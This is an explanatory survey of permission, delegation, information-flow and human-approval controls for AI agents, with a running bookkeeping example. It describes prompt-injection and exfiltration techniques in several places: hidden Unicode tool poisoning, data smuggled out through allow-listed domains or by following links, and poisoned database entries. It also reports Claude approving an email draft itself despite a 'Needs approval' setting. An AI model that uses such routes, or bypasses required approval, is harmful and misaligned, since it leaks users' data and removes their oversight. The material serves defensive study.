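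Because the action and resource stay fixed, AgentCap can't narrow a right to change the whole ledger to a right to change only November's entries, whereas a macaroon could. Instead, the assistant limits what it delegates by holding separate tokens for reading and writing and passing on only those for reading. This works well if the people who wrote the policy defined small enough rights.

In the developers' tests, AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to widen delegated rights or use them in an unrelated session, and checking a chain of three handoffs took about 0.15 milliseconds. On AgentDojo, which tests planted instructions more generally, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate with GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero, while the share of tasks completed under attack barely changed, at 75.0% against 75.7%. Without attacks, AgentCap reduced completed tasks by 7.2 percentage points. Kabbinamakki Suresh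 and Gao ran each condition only once and didn't test attackers who adapt to the system.

A server must also connect the grant to the call it permits. Bucci describes a deployed system that signed the permissions and the request separately. An attacker attached a different request to valid permissions, and the operators fixed the flaw by using one signature for both.

### Expiry and revocation during a task

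Write permission that was appropriate when the task began may no longer be appropriate ten minutes later. The bookkeeper might cancel the job, or the checker might start making requests unrelated to invoices.

Short lifetimes limit how long an outdated or stolen token works. A reconciliation can take much longer than 30 seconds, so the assistant has to keep requesting tokens, and each request repeats the policy checks. Bucci regards expiry as a practical aid and holds that authority should end when the reason for it ends. A token with twenty minutes left still works after the agents finish the reconciliation, unless somebody tells the server the task is over.

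Revocation withdraws a token before it expires. AgentCap checks every link of a chain on every call, so revoking the assistant's token also disables the tokens the checker received from it. But an agent can sometimes have the same right through two chains. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, which lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent chain remains valid.

How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how often the system checks. Patil divides tools into three levels of risk:

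- For high-risk tools, the service must approve every call, so it blocks any call that an agent makes after the revocation.
- For medium-risk tools, agents check for revocations at fixed intervals.
- For low-risk tools, the organisation relies on an audit afterwards.

If the interval is 30 seconds and a faulty agent changes two ledger entries per second, it could alter 60 entries before the revocation reaches it. Anything that changes the ledger or sends money therefore belongs in the high-risk group. Even in that group, a call and a revocation can cross in transit, and Bucci considers this race unavoidable.

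The effect of revocation also depends on how far an action has gone. According to Zhou and Zhang, revocation can block future reads, but it can't remove information the agent has stored or recall a delivered email. Once an agent has submitted a payment, only the service processing it can stop it. If the connection then fails, revocation prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first succeeded. The system should treat the money as possibly spent until the bank confirms what happened.

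Withdrawing *all* of an agent's rights may be unnecessary. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) distinguishes the rights an agent received, *D*, from those it may use at a given time, *E*(*t*), and requires the usable rights to be a subset of the received ones (*E*(*t*) ⊆ *D*). In the paper's example, the last agent in a chain may read and write until a monitor reports a security problem with an agent earlier in the chain. The last agent then keeps its credentials and can still read, but the system refuses its writes.

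Warnings can also travel up the chain. If the checker reads hostile text, the system can re-examine what the assistant plans to do with the checker's work, while unrelated tasks continue. If information about an agent's condition is missing or out of date, the system refuses the request. Khan and Syed present worked examples but no measurements, and their model relies on a separate monitor to detect the problem.

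AgentCap includes a simple monitor that gives each agent a starting trust score of 0.8. An anomaly, such as a refused request, reduces the score by 30%, and a normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Under the default settings, an agent loses its write access after two anomalies and all access after three.

These settings penalize honest mistakes heavily. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money. One refused request lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal results to qualify again under the published formula. A company that runs dozens of reconciliations a day might find that acceptable, but for an assistant that makes only a few calls per task, a single refusal could block payments for days.

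### Training models to grant less

In many systems, the orchestrator's model still chooses which rights to pass on. *From Procedures to Permissions* (November 2026) tests whether training can improve these choices. Ordinary training records are a poor guide because they show which files a sub-agent opened but not which ones it needed.

The researchers built training examples from Agent Skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and supporting files for doing a type of work. For each skill, a language model wrote a task and a step-by-step procedure that listed the tools and files for each step. A teacher model then completed the task with sub-agents, using the procedure to decide what each one should receive. In a separate step, the same model judged the results without seeing the procedure, and the researchers kept the 2,871 of 4,413 runs that passed. They left the procedures out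 of the final training examples, so the trained model had to work out what to grant each sub-agent from the task alone.

Two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, were trained and tested on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark in which a main agent assigns tools and files to sub-agents. *Precision* in the table measures how closely the granted access matched what the subtasks needed, and unnecessary access lowers the score. All figures are for the larger model.

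| Training | Tasks completed | Tool precision | File precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 59.9% | 35.4% |
| Full method | 56.6% | 73.3% | 59.5% |
| Teacher had no written procedure | 53.5% | 63.6% | 38.3% |
| No filtering by the judge | 49.2% | 57.7% | 30.5% |
| Examples without the grants | 40.7% | 50.9% | 27.0% |
| Chain-of-Agents, a dataset on collaboration | 48.1% | 55.2% | 22.4% |
| ToolMind, a dataset on tool use | 46.5% | 42.3% | 24.1% |

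With the full method, the model granted narrower rights and completed 11.6 percentage points more tasks. The smaller model also improved, completing 45.0% of tasks instead of 38.8% and raising its file precision from 21.7% to 43.9%. Narrower grants didn't cause sub-agents to fail more often overall, which rebuts part of the case for inheriting everything.

Most of the improvement in task completion, though, probably came from things the examples taught other than narrower grants. When the teacher had no written procedure, completion still rose by 8.5 points, while file precision rose by only 2.9.

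The two comparison datasets slightly raised task completion but lowered both kinds of precision. A developer who measures only completed tasks could therefore train a model to grant more access than before without noticing.

One test case asked whether satellite images, survey data and a legal document justified a boundary change. The untrained model gave each of three sub-agents an entire folder and three tools for reading and searching. The trained model gave the image analyst only two images, a metadata file and one tool for reading them, and was similarly selective with the other sub-agents. The trained model completed all five rounds of the task, while the untrained model completed four.

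Write permission had less room for improvement, since the larger model's score for complying with read-only restrictions started at 96.1% and rose to 98.1%. The model's main fault was granting access to too many files and tools, which matters more for leaks than for unwanted changes.

Even after training, about two-fifths of the file access was unnecessary by the benchmark's measure. The researchers didn't test whether planted text could persuade the trained model to grant more. A company could reasonably let such a model propose a grant, then apply the intersection rule outside the model so that a bad proposal can't exceed the role's limits.

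### How far the standards have got

The leading protocols don't yet require rights to shrink at each handoff. Zhou and Zhang say that MCP's authorisation rules and A2A standardise how parties identify themselves and the broad scopes they may use, while research systems attach authority to particular operations. In A2A, a signed Agent Card establishes who an agent claims to be, but Wei and Xiong note that it doesn't limit the authority a caller passes on. The cA2A proposal would add a record of every handoff and credentials that narrow at each step.

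OAuth's token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests supply some of the necessary parts. But Muruaga objects that neither makes the infrastructure calculate a smaller scope at each handoff or consider what an agent has already done.

Official work is at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has opened a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents through its cybersecurity centre. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's document is still an editor's draft and mainly lists what future standards should contain. Bucci wants those standards to require that authority be checked at the moment an agent acts, to separate the lifetime of a credential from that of a task, and to provide a way to verify that a chain of delegation is unbroken.

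Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems with a model that covers grants, plans, delegation, information flow and changes during a task. They found strong solutions to each part but no system that covered all five. They prove that, under stated assumptions, delegation in their model can only narrow authority, but they haven't measured the model in use.

The main obstacle is agreeing on what a right means. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The company's policy records this correctly, but the credential grants only a general permission to send email, so the mail service cannot enforce the limits on content and recipient. Inside one company, the same team can define the rights, roles and checks, and can apply the intersection rule today. If the bookkeeper's company wants the accounting firm's agent to correct November's entries and nothing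 else, the two organisations must first agree on how to express that limit, and the ledger server must be able to enforce it.

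## Permitted actions that combine into a forbidden result

Even if every agent receives only the rights its role needs, combining some of those rights can cause harm. The bookkeeper's assistant is allowed to read the ledger so it can do the reconciliation, and to send email so it can ask suppliers about invoices. If it copies the ledger into an email to a stranger, it leaks the company's accounts using two permissions it was meant to have.

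Checking each call separately won't prevent this. The ledger server receives a permitted request to read and the mailbox server a permitted request to send, and neither has any record of what happened at the other. Muruaga calls this a confused deputy at the level of combined actions. Intersecting the assistant's rights with those of its role doesn't help either, because the right to read and the right to send both belong in the intersection.

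### Three capabilities in one session

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", described the most common dangerous combination. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written
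- a way to communicate with the outside world

The untrusted content contains the attacker's instructions, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the outside channel sends that data to the attacker. Many tools that aren't meant for sending messages still provide such a channel. For example, a tool that loads an image from the web can send stolen data in the image's address.

The risk depends on which tools an agent has in one session, so nobody can judge it from a single tool. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. Suppose the bookkeeper's company lets its mailbox server read email but not send it. If the company then installs a currency converter that fetches web pages, the agent can send data out through the converter. A reviewer who approves one server at a time could approve both.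 Some servers provide all three capabilities by themselves, including GitHub's, as the leak from private repositories showed.

This account explains data theft but not every harm from planted text. An attacker needs only untrusted content and an agent that can make payments to redirect a payment, and no private data has to leave the company.

Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely, and thinks the outside channel is usually the easiest part to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing web requests. Planted text can still distort ChatGPT's answers in this mode.

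It is hard to block every way an agent can send data out, as two cases in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* show. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only listed domains, but the list included Anthropic's own, which let PromptArmor get the agent to upload files to an attacker's Anthropic account. In the Claude chat application, the web tool could not open addresses that the model had composed itself, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site whose links let Claude spell out a user's name, city and employer one letter at a time. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

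A model that resists attacks might make the combination safe enough to keep. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack three Claude models running in Claude Code's auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded across 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. If those scenarios were a random sample, the result would imply that at most about 4% of such scenarios are breakable. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a malicious software package's documentation tells the agent to run a second, harmful package.

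### Forbidding combinations

Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, puts a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway holds a scope for each agent, *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*). *R*, *A* and *D* are the permitted resources, action types (such as reading or sending outside the company) and data classes, which the intersection rule narrows at each handoff. *X* is the set of forbidden pairs of action types. In symbols, a parent's scope *S*₁ and the scope of the child's role *S*₂ combine into:

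*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The gateway enforces the forbidden pairs as follows:

1. Before the session, the company assigns every tool to an action type and writes the forbidden pairs.
2. During the session, the gateway records each action type that any agent has used.
3. When an agent proposes a call, the gateway checks whether its type forms a forbidden pair with a type already on the record.
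4. If it does, the gateway refuses the call. Otherwise, and if the call passes the other checks, the gateway records the type and forwards the call.

If the company forbids the pair "read confidential data" and "send externally", the assistant can't email a stranger after reading the ledger. Because the record covers the whole session, the gateway also blocks the email if the checker read the ledger. The rule is crude because it ignores the order of the two actions. An assistant that has already emailed a supplier can't read the ledger later in the session, even though that email could not have leaked it.

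An attacker can also use more steps, such as copying a confidential file into a new document and then sending the document to a colleague. Checking for forbidden pairs doesn't catch this if no two of the steps form such a pair. The gateway therefore also accepts rules that forbid sequences of three or more action types.

Every call must meet six conditions. One includes the combination check and also covers the agent's scope and its budgets, such as one for irreversible actions. The other five require an identified agent, a link to the current task, approval for high-impact actions, a working log, and a fit with an intent that somebody declared before the session began. On an idle laptop, 99% of the full checks took less than about a quarter of a millisecond.

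#### What the two theorems assume

Muruaga's theorem that reachable harm never grows at a handoff requires scopes to shrink and the receiving agent to inherit a damage limit. It also requires the infrastructure to score each resource's potential harm the same way for every agent.

A second theorem states that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. It assumes that:

- every forbidden outcome requires some particular pair of action types
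- *X* contains at least one such pair for every forbidden outcome
- the gateway decides on calls one at a time
- *X* doesn't change during the session

A forbidden outcome can occur only if the gateway allows both actions in a listed pair. But when the later action arrives, the earlier one is already on the record, so the gateway refuses the later one.

Deciding on calls one at a time matters when sub-agents work in parallel, as it did for the shared purchase limit. The assumption that the list is complete is the difficult one. The theorem shows that the gateway enforces the list correctly, but the company must still think of every dangerous pair.

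### Inserting the attack directly

The results of most prompt injection tests depend on whether the model follows the injected instructions. Muruaga removed that uncertainty by assuming the model had already done so. In the simulated environments of the AgentDojo benchmark, the test program inserted the benchmark's attack call after the agent's first legitimate tool call, as if the model had written it. The test covered 609 pairs, each combining a user task with an attack.

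| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration (sending out data or money) | 75–100%, depending on the environment | 0% |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding false calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some inserted attacks failed even without the gateway because they needed data the agent had not yet fetched.

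Only the exfiltration result is good evidence for forbidding combinations, because the check against declared intent produced most of the improvement on destruction and manipulation. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used an action type that the user's task also needed, such as when both the user and the attacker wanted a new calendar event. The other four deleted files, which the gateway allowed because Muruaga's list did not include the pair "read" and "delete".

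A separate test on the InjecAgent benchmark measured the effect of such an omission. With the full list, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The benchmark also has 510 attacks that do harm directly, and 60.4% of these succeeded even with the full list, because a single permitted action was enough to do the harm. A payment to the wrong account would be an attack of this kind.

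The gateway also depends on the company assigning each tool to the right action type. On a third benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because two types of tool that send data out had been assigned to "write".

#### What the protection cost

To measure how much the gateway reduced the agent's usefulness, Muruaga ran 949 pairs of tasks and attacks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, this time without inserting the attack call. Without the gateway, the agent completed about 84% of the users' tasks. In the strict setting, where the gateway refused every action that needed approval, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points. In the interactive setting, where a simulated person approved any call that lacked only approval, it fell by 8.6 points. The second figure therefore doesn't include delays or mistaken refusals by a real person.

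The losses varied by environment. Banking tasks lost 18.8 points in the strict setting, while travel tasks lost nothing in the interactive one.

#### What the results leave open

The list may have been incomplete even though no exfiltration attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Muruaga's measure of coverage counts only the forbidden outcomes that the list's author thought of. Muruaga also corrected faulty settings for each environment before the final runs, so the results are for a carefully adjusted list, and a company's first draft may do worse.

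The inserted attack came at a fixed point and did not change after refusals. Muruaga separately designed 24 attack variants that used knowledge of the system, and 23 failed. The other succeeded by reading the data in one session and sending it in another, which worked because the gateway starts a new record for each session. An assistant with a lasting memory could leak the ledger this way.

It is also unclear whether stopping these attacks required combination rules. Progent, which checks individual tool calls and their arguments, also had an attack success rate of zero and completed about as many tasks when Muruaga ran it with handwritten policies on the same benchmark. Combination rules are a general way to describe the danger, but for a known set of tools, precise limits on each call may work just as well.

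### Tracking where information came from

Information-flow control takes the data into account, as well as the types of action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a Microsoft system called FIDES, which works in three steps:

1. *Label the data.* A confidentiality label lists who may read an item. An integrity label records whether its source is trusted.
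2. *Combine the labels.* Anything derived from two items is readable only by people who may read both, and it is untrusted if either item is.
3. *Check before acting.* One policy allows consequential actions only if nothing untrusted influenced them. Another allows a message only if every recipient may read everything that went into it.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. A reply based on both emails may be read only by people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send him the same reply.

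Labels stay attached to information when a model rewords it, whereas a text filter has to recognise the new wording. But the system usually can't tell which parts of the input a model used, so it must assume the model used all of it. One email from a stranger then makes all the agent's later output untrusted, and every private document the agent reads shortens the list of permitted readers for that output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end state label explosion, where every item carries every label and tracking becomes useless.

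#### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing work between a privileged model, which has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name without seeing them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this keeps the privileged model from being labeled as exposed to untrusted text, so the system can allow more actions.

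The split left a gap, which Google DeepMind's CaMeL was designed to close. If the quarantined model looks up an address in a hostile document, it may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will use it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the solution. Applied to the invoices, it would work like this:

1. The privileged model reads only the bookkeeper's request. It writes a short program that fetches November's invoices, finds the matching ledger entries and pays what is due.
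2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step requires understanding an email, the quarantined model extracts the invoice number and the amount.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and passes the tags on to any value calculated from it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags. For example, it might require that the account number in a payment come from the company's approved list.

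The planted email can't add a step that changes the bank details, because the program was finished before any model read the email. It can still make the quarantined model report the wrong amount, so the company must compare that amount with the original order.

FIDES is more flexible because it hides only the data that would make the planner's label stricter, and it can reveal a short answer from the quarantined model. For example, the planner can query that model for a yes or no on whether an email requests a meeting. The answer is still untrusted, but it is too short to contain new instructions, so a policy may accept it.

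A short answer can still have serious consequences. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source whether a draft is approved for external release, where a single "yes" could release a confidential document. Besides limiting the length of the answer, a system should therefore check whether the source has the right to make that decision.

#### What FIDES achieved

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o as the model, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its policies switched off, and none on FIDES with them on. The next table gives the percentage of tasks each system completed when not under attack.

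| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Team chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text let the agent complete many more tasks under the policies in three of the four environments, but FIDES still completed far fewer there than an unprotected agent. Some tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the names of hidden values. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other failures are harder to avoid, because in over 40% of the banking and team-chat tasks, what the agent should do depends on what it reads. Some banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file.

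Zero successful attacks is a weaker result than it appears. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear, which is information a company doesn't have. They also left out attacks that altered the text of an answer without changing what the agent did or leaking confidential data.

FIDES also controls only direct flows of data, so someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may learn something from it. For example, if the agent contacts a lawyer only when a supplier disputes an invoice, the contact reveals the dispute. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this because doing so would block almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

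#### Rules that span a whole plan

CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement such as "every dispute the assistant opens must be resolved or passed to the bookkeeper". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it runs. It turns the program into a map of possible steps and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns that path to the model, which can rewrite the plan.

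This combines the two remedies, since a rule can refer to both the order of actions and the source of a value. It also avoids starting a task that the policy would stop halfway. However, the map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

#### When one protected agent instructs another

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the whole group. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database.

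The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as the user's request. The planner wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and emailed the data to the attacker. The researchers prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data has this weakness.

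Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving planner never reads the data. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Because the last two rates are so close, the demonstration is better evidence than the averages that protecting each agent separately leaves a weakness. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the drop was small with the strongest models.

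At the bookkeeper's company, the checker's report therefore has to reach the assistant as data. If the report becomes part of the assistant's instructions, the labels on the planted email are lost.

#### Labels in released products

Microsoft has begun to put these ideas into products. GitHub's MCP server can now label issues in public repositories as untrusted and content from private repositories as private. A policy can then block an agent from posting publicly once it has read both, which would have prevented the leak in the GitHub case. The policy doesn't interrupt an agent that works only on public repositories or only on private ones.

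FIDES became part of Microsoft's Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), it treats unlabeled tools as trusted and public, the opposite of MCP's cautious defaults for annotations. If a developer forgets to label the mailbox tool, the planted email counts as trusted, and the policy won't block the actions that follow. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

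### An honest task that needs all three capabilities

Suppose a supplier emails to ask why invoice 1051 is unpaid, and the bookkeeper tells the assistant to answer. The assistant has to read an outsider's email, look in the private ledger and send a message outside the company.

If the company has forbidden reading confidential data and sending messages externally in the same session, the gateway blocks the reply. In Muruaga's system, the declared intent can lift the ban on a pair of actions, so the company could make an exception for this task. But the combination rule would then allow an email containing the whole ledger as well as a reply about invoice 1051. The gateway's other checks may still limit which resources the assistant can reach, but they don't examine the message's content.

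Information-flow tracking can make the distinction if the labels are detailed enough. The company could label each ledger entry as readable only by its own staff and the supplier named in the entry. A reply based only on the entry for invoice 1051 could then go to that invoice's supplier. If the assistant also used another supplier's entry, the combined label would exclude the recipient, and the policy would block the message.

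If the whole ledger has a single label, "staff only", tracking blocks the legitimate reply too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises this difficulty, because an agent may legitimately need to release some sensitive information. The policy can allow an exception when the decision to send came only from trusted text, here the bookkeeper's request. But the planted text might still affect the wording, for example by causing the quarantined model to write a promise to pay money the company doesn't owe.

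The task becomes harder if the bookkeeper says "deal with the suppliers' emails", because the right action then depends on what each email says. FIDES could let the quarantined model choose from a fixed list, such as "report payment status" or "request a missing document", and leave anything else to the bookkeeper. This would cover routine questions, but not an unusual request that needs several steps.

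Tracking is clearly the better remedy for this task, but it requires far more work. Someone has to label the ledger, write policies for the tools and accept that the agent can't freely change its plan in response to what it reads. By contrast, Muruaga needed only three to nine forbidden pairs per environment for combination rules. A company that can't label its data could still use these rules for agents that never need to send private information outside.

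### Facts inferred from harmless sources

Both remedies have trouble when the secret isn't in any one source. Suppose the outside accounting firm's agent may read the company's monthly payroll totals and employees' start dates, but no individual salaries. The total was €41,000 in October and €45,200 in November. One person started on 1 November, and nothing else changed. The agent can work out that the new employee earns €4,200 a month.

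A combination rule won't catch this if all the actions have the same type, "read". The company could create separate types for payroll totals and joining dates and forbid the pair, but only if someone had anticipated the inference. That rule would also stop the firm from checking the payroll against the number of staff, which may be part of its job.

Information-flow tracking fails for a more basic reason, even when the system applies its rule correctly. The rule assumes that a conclusion is never more sensitive than the facts behind it, so it gives a combined result the least strict label that respects the labels on all its sources. If the firm may read the totals and the dates, it may therefore read anything derived from them, including the salary.

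Tracking does help if one of the sources is restricted. If only staff may see the joining dates, a salary calculated from them can't go to the firm, even if the message doesn't mention a date.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests softer labels that measure how much information an output carries about each labelled source. In principle, the label on each payroll total would show that it carries a little information about every salary, and the company could limit how much reaches the firm. But these amounts don't simply add up, because either total alone reveals very little about the new employee's pay, while the two together reveal it exactly.

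Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorisation for agents and name limits on aggregation as one of the two main unresolved gaps. For now, the company has to consider such inferences when it grants access. It could treat the payroll totals as salary data and withhold them from the firm's agent, or give the agent only a yearly total, which would make one person's pay much harder to work out.

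## Human approval and the record of who authorised what

Many of these controls leave the hardest cases to a person, and in those cases the protection is only as good as that person's answer. For example, the payment server may hold a payment to a new account until the bookkeeper agrees. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask users to approve actions while the agent works.

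An approval is *informed* if the person sees the real action, understands what it will do, can refuse, and is asked before it takes effect. A click on "Allow" proves none of these. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) starts from the same problem, that consent screens make agreeing easy but do little to establish understanding. It reports an experiment with 293 people on consent screens for a children's learning app.

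### Seeing the real action

Before an agent can use a new server, the host typically shows the user the server's tools and asks for approval. MCP doesn't require the text on the approval screen to match the text the model receives. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested eight attacks by a malicious server, most of them forms of tool poisoning. In all eight, the attacker's text reached the material that a host passes to the model. Four got past a simple filter for suspicious phrases. The text of one of those four was also invisible on the approval screen, so a user could not have caught it by reading carefully.

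The results were the same with three separately written server libraries, which suggests that the cause lies in the protocol's rules rather than in one library's code. But the filter and the screen were simple stand-ins for real products, and Rashidi didn't test whether any model would follow the text. The study shows that approval screens can fail this way, but it doesn't measure how many do.

Rashidi recommends that the approval screen show exactly what the model will receive, or reject any text it can't display. The host should also store a fingerprint of the approved tool definition and ask again if the definition changes. MCP did not force a new approval in any of the eight tests, even when the server replaced a harmless definition after the user had accepted it.

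### Understanding what it does

A user can see an action accurately and still miss what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the bookkeeper's. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

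Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person decided whether to approve each of twelve requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
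| The user's original rule and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The one-sentence summary may have helped further. After adjustment, its result was 7.9 percentage points better than the plain log's, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The summary had no visible advantage when the violation depended on a link across several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

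Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Reviewing requests was their only task, and half of the requests were unsafe. The bookkeeper might see one unsafe request in thousands while busy with other work, and would probably catch a smaller share of them.

A good summary also depends on software that can trace where the file's contents came from. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions itself, one agent's rate of completed unsafe actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Blocking therefore looks more dependable than asking a person for approval when software can recognise the violation.

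People's ratings of their own understanding are weaker evidence, because they don't show whether that understanding is correct. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people used two MCP consent screens and rated how well they understood what they had authorised. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for the researchers' own design and 4 for the other.

### Being able to refuse

Some products act without giving the user a chance to refuse. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) covers five commercial agents, tested in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked the user to approve every action covered by a permission setting. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

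Users should also be able to withdraw an approval they gave earlier. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke folder access from within Claude Cowork, a desktop agent. A new session started without the access, but an old session still had it when the user returned. The only remedies they found were uninstalling the app and, where available, using the operating system's own controls. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date.

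A refusal can also be too narrow. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that products let users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. If the bookkeeper refuses to let the assistant change a supplier's bank details in the ledger, the assistant might try to enter the new account directly in a payment. The payment is a different call, so a host that recorded only the first refusal would treat it as a new request.

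### Getting the question in time

The Claude chatbot lets users mark a tool as "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner found that with this setting, Claude sometimes approved an action itself, in one case creating an email draft. When asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but Claude was supposed to ask the user first. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not keep the tool and prevent Claude from approving its own actions.

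A server, like the host, can request a person's approval, using the `input_required` result that MCP introduced in July 2026. The payment server can look up the account and amount for invoice 1047, then hold the payment while the host prompts the bookkeeper. It pays only if the client repeats the call with the bookkeeper's agreement attached.

The server often has information the host lacks, such as whether the company has paid this account before. According to the Model Context Protocol's release announcement, Supabase wants to use the feature to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it. The server can also refuse to act until it receives an answer, regardless of what the model outputs.

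But the server receives only a message from the client, which doesn't prove that a person answered, because a host could let a model fill in the reply. The server must also check that the second call has the same amount and account as the first, or the bookkeeper may confirm one payment and the server may make another. The feature protects against a misled agent but not against a malicious server, which can act without requesting confirmation.

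### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to examine approval prompts less carefully as they become more frequent. Wang and colleagues point out that a single instruction to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. Users can avoid these prompts by choosing "always allow", but each choice widens the agent's access, and the products the researchers examined have no systematic way to narrow it again.

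Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee described the constant requests as exhausting. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true figures are probably worse.

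The same paper cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most requests from a coding agent are presumably harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone doesn't prove fatigue. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know how often users approve requests they should have refused.

In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. Focusing on riskier requests is a sensible use of limited attention, but it would miss the false invoice, because a checker with only read access can get it paid.

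### Asking each time or deciding in advance

If frequent questions wear people down, one remedy is to have them write standing rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

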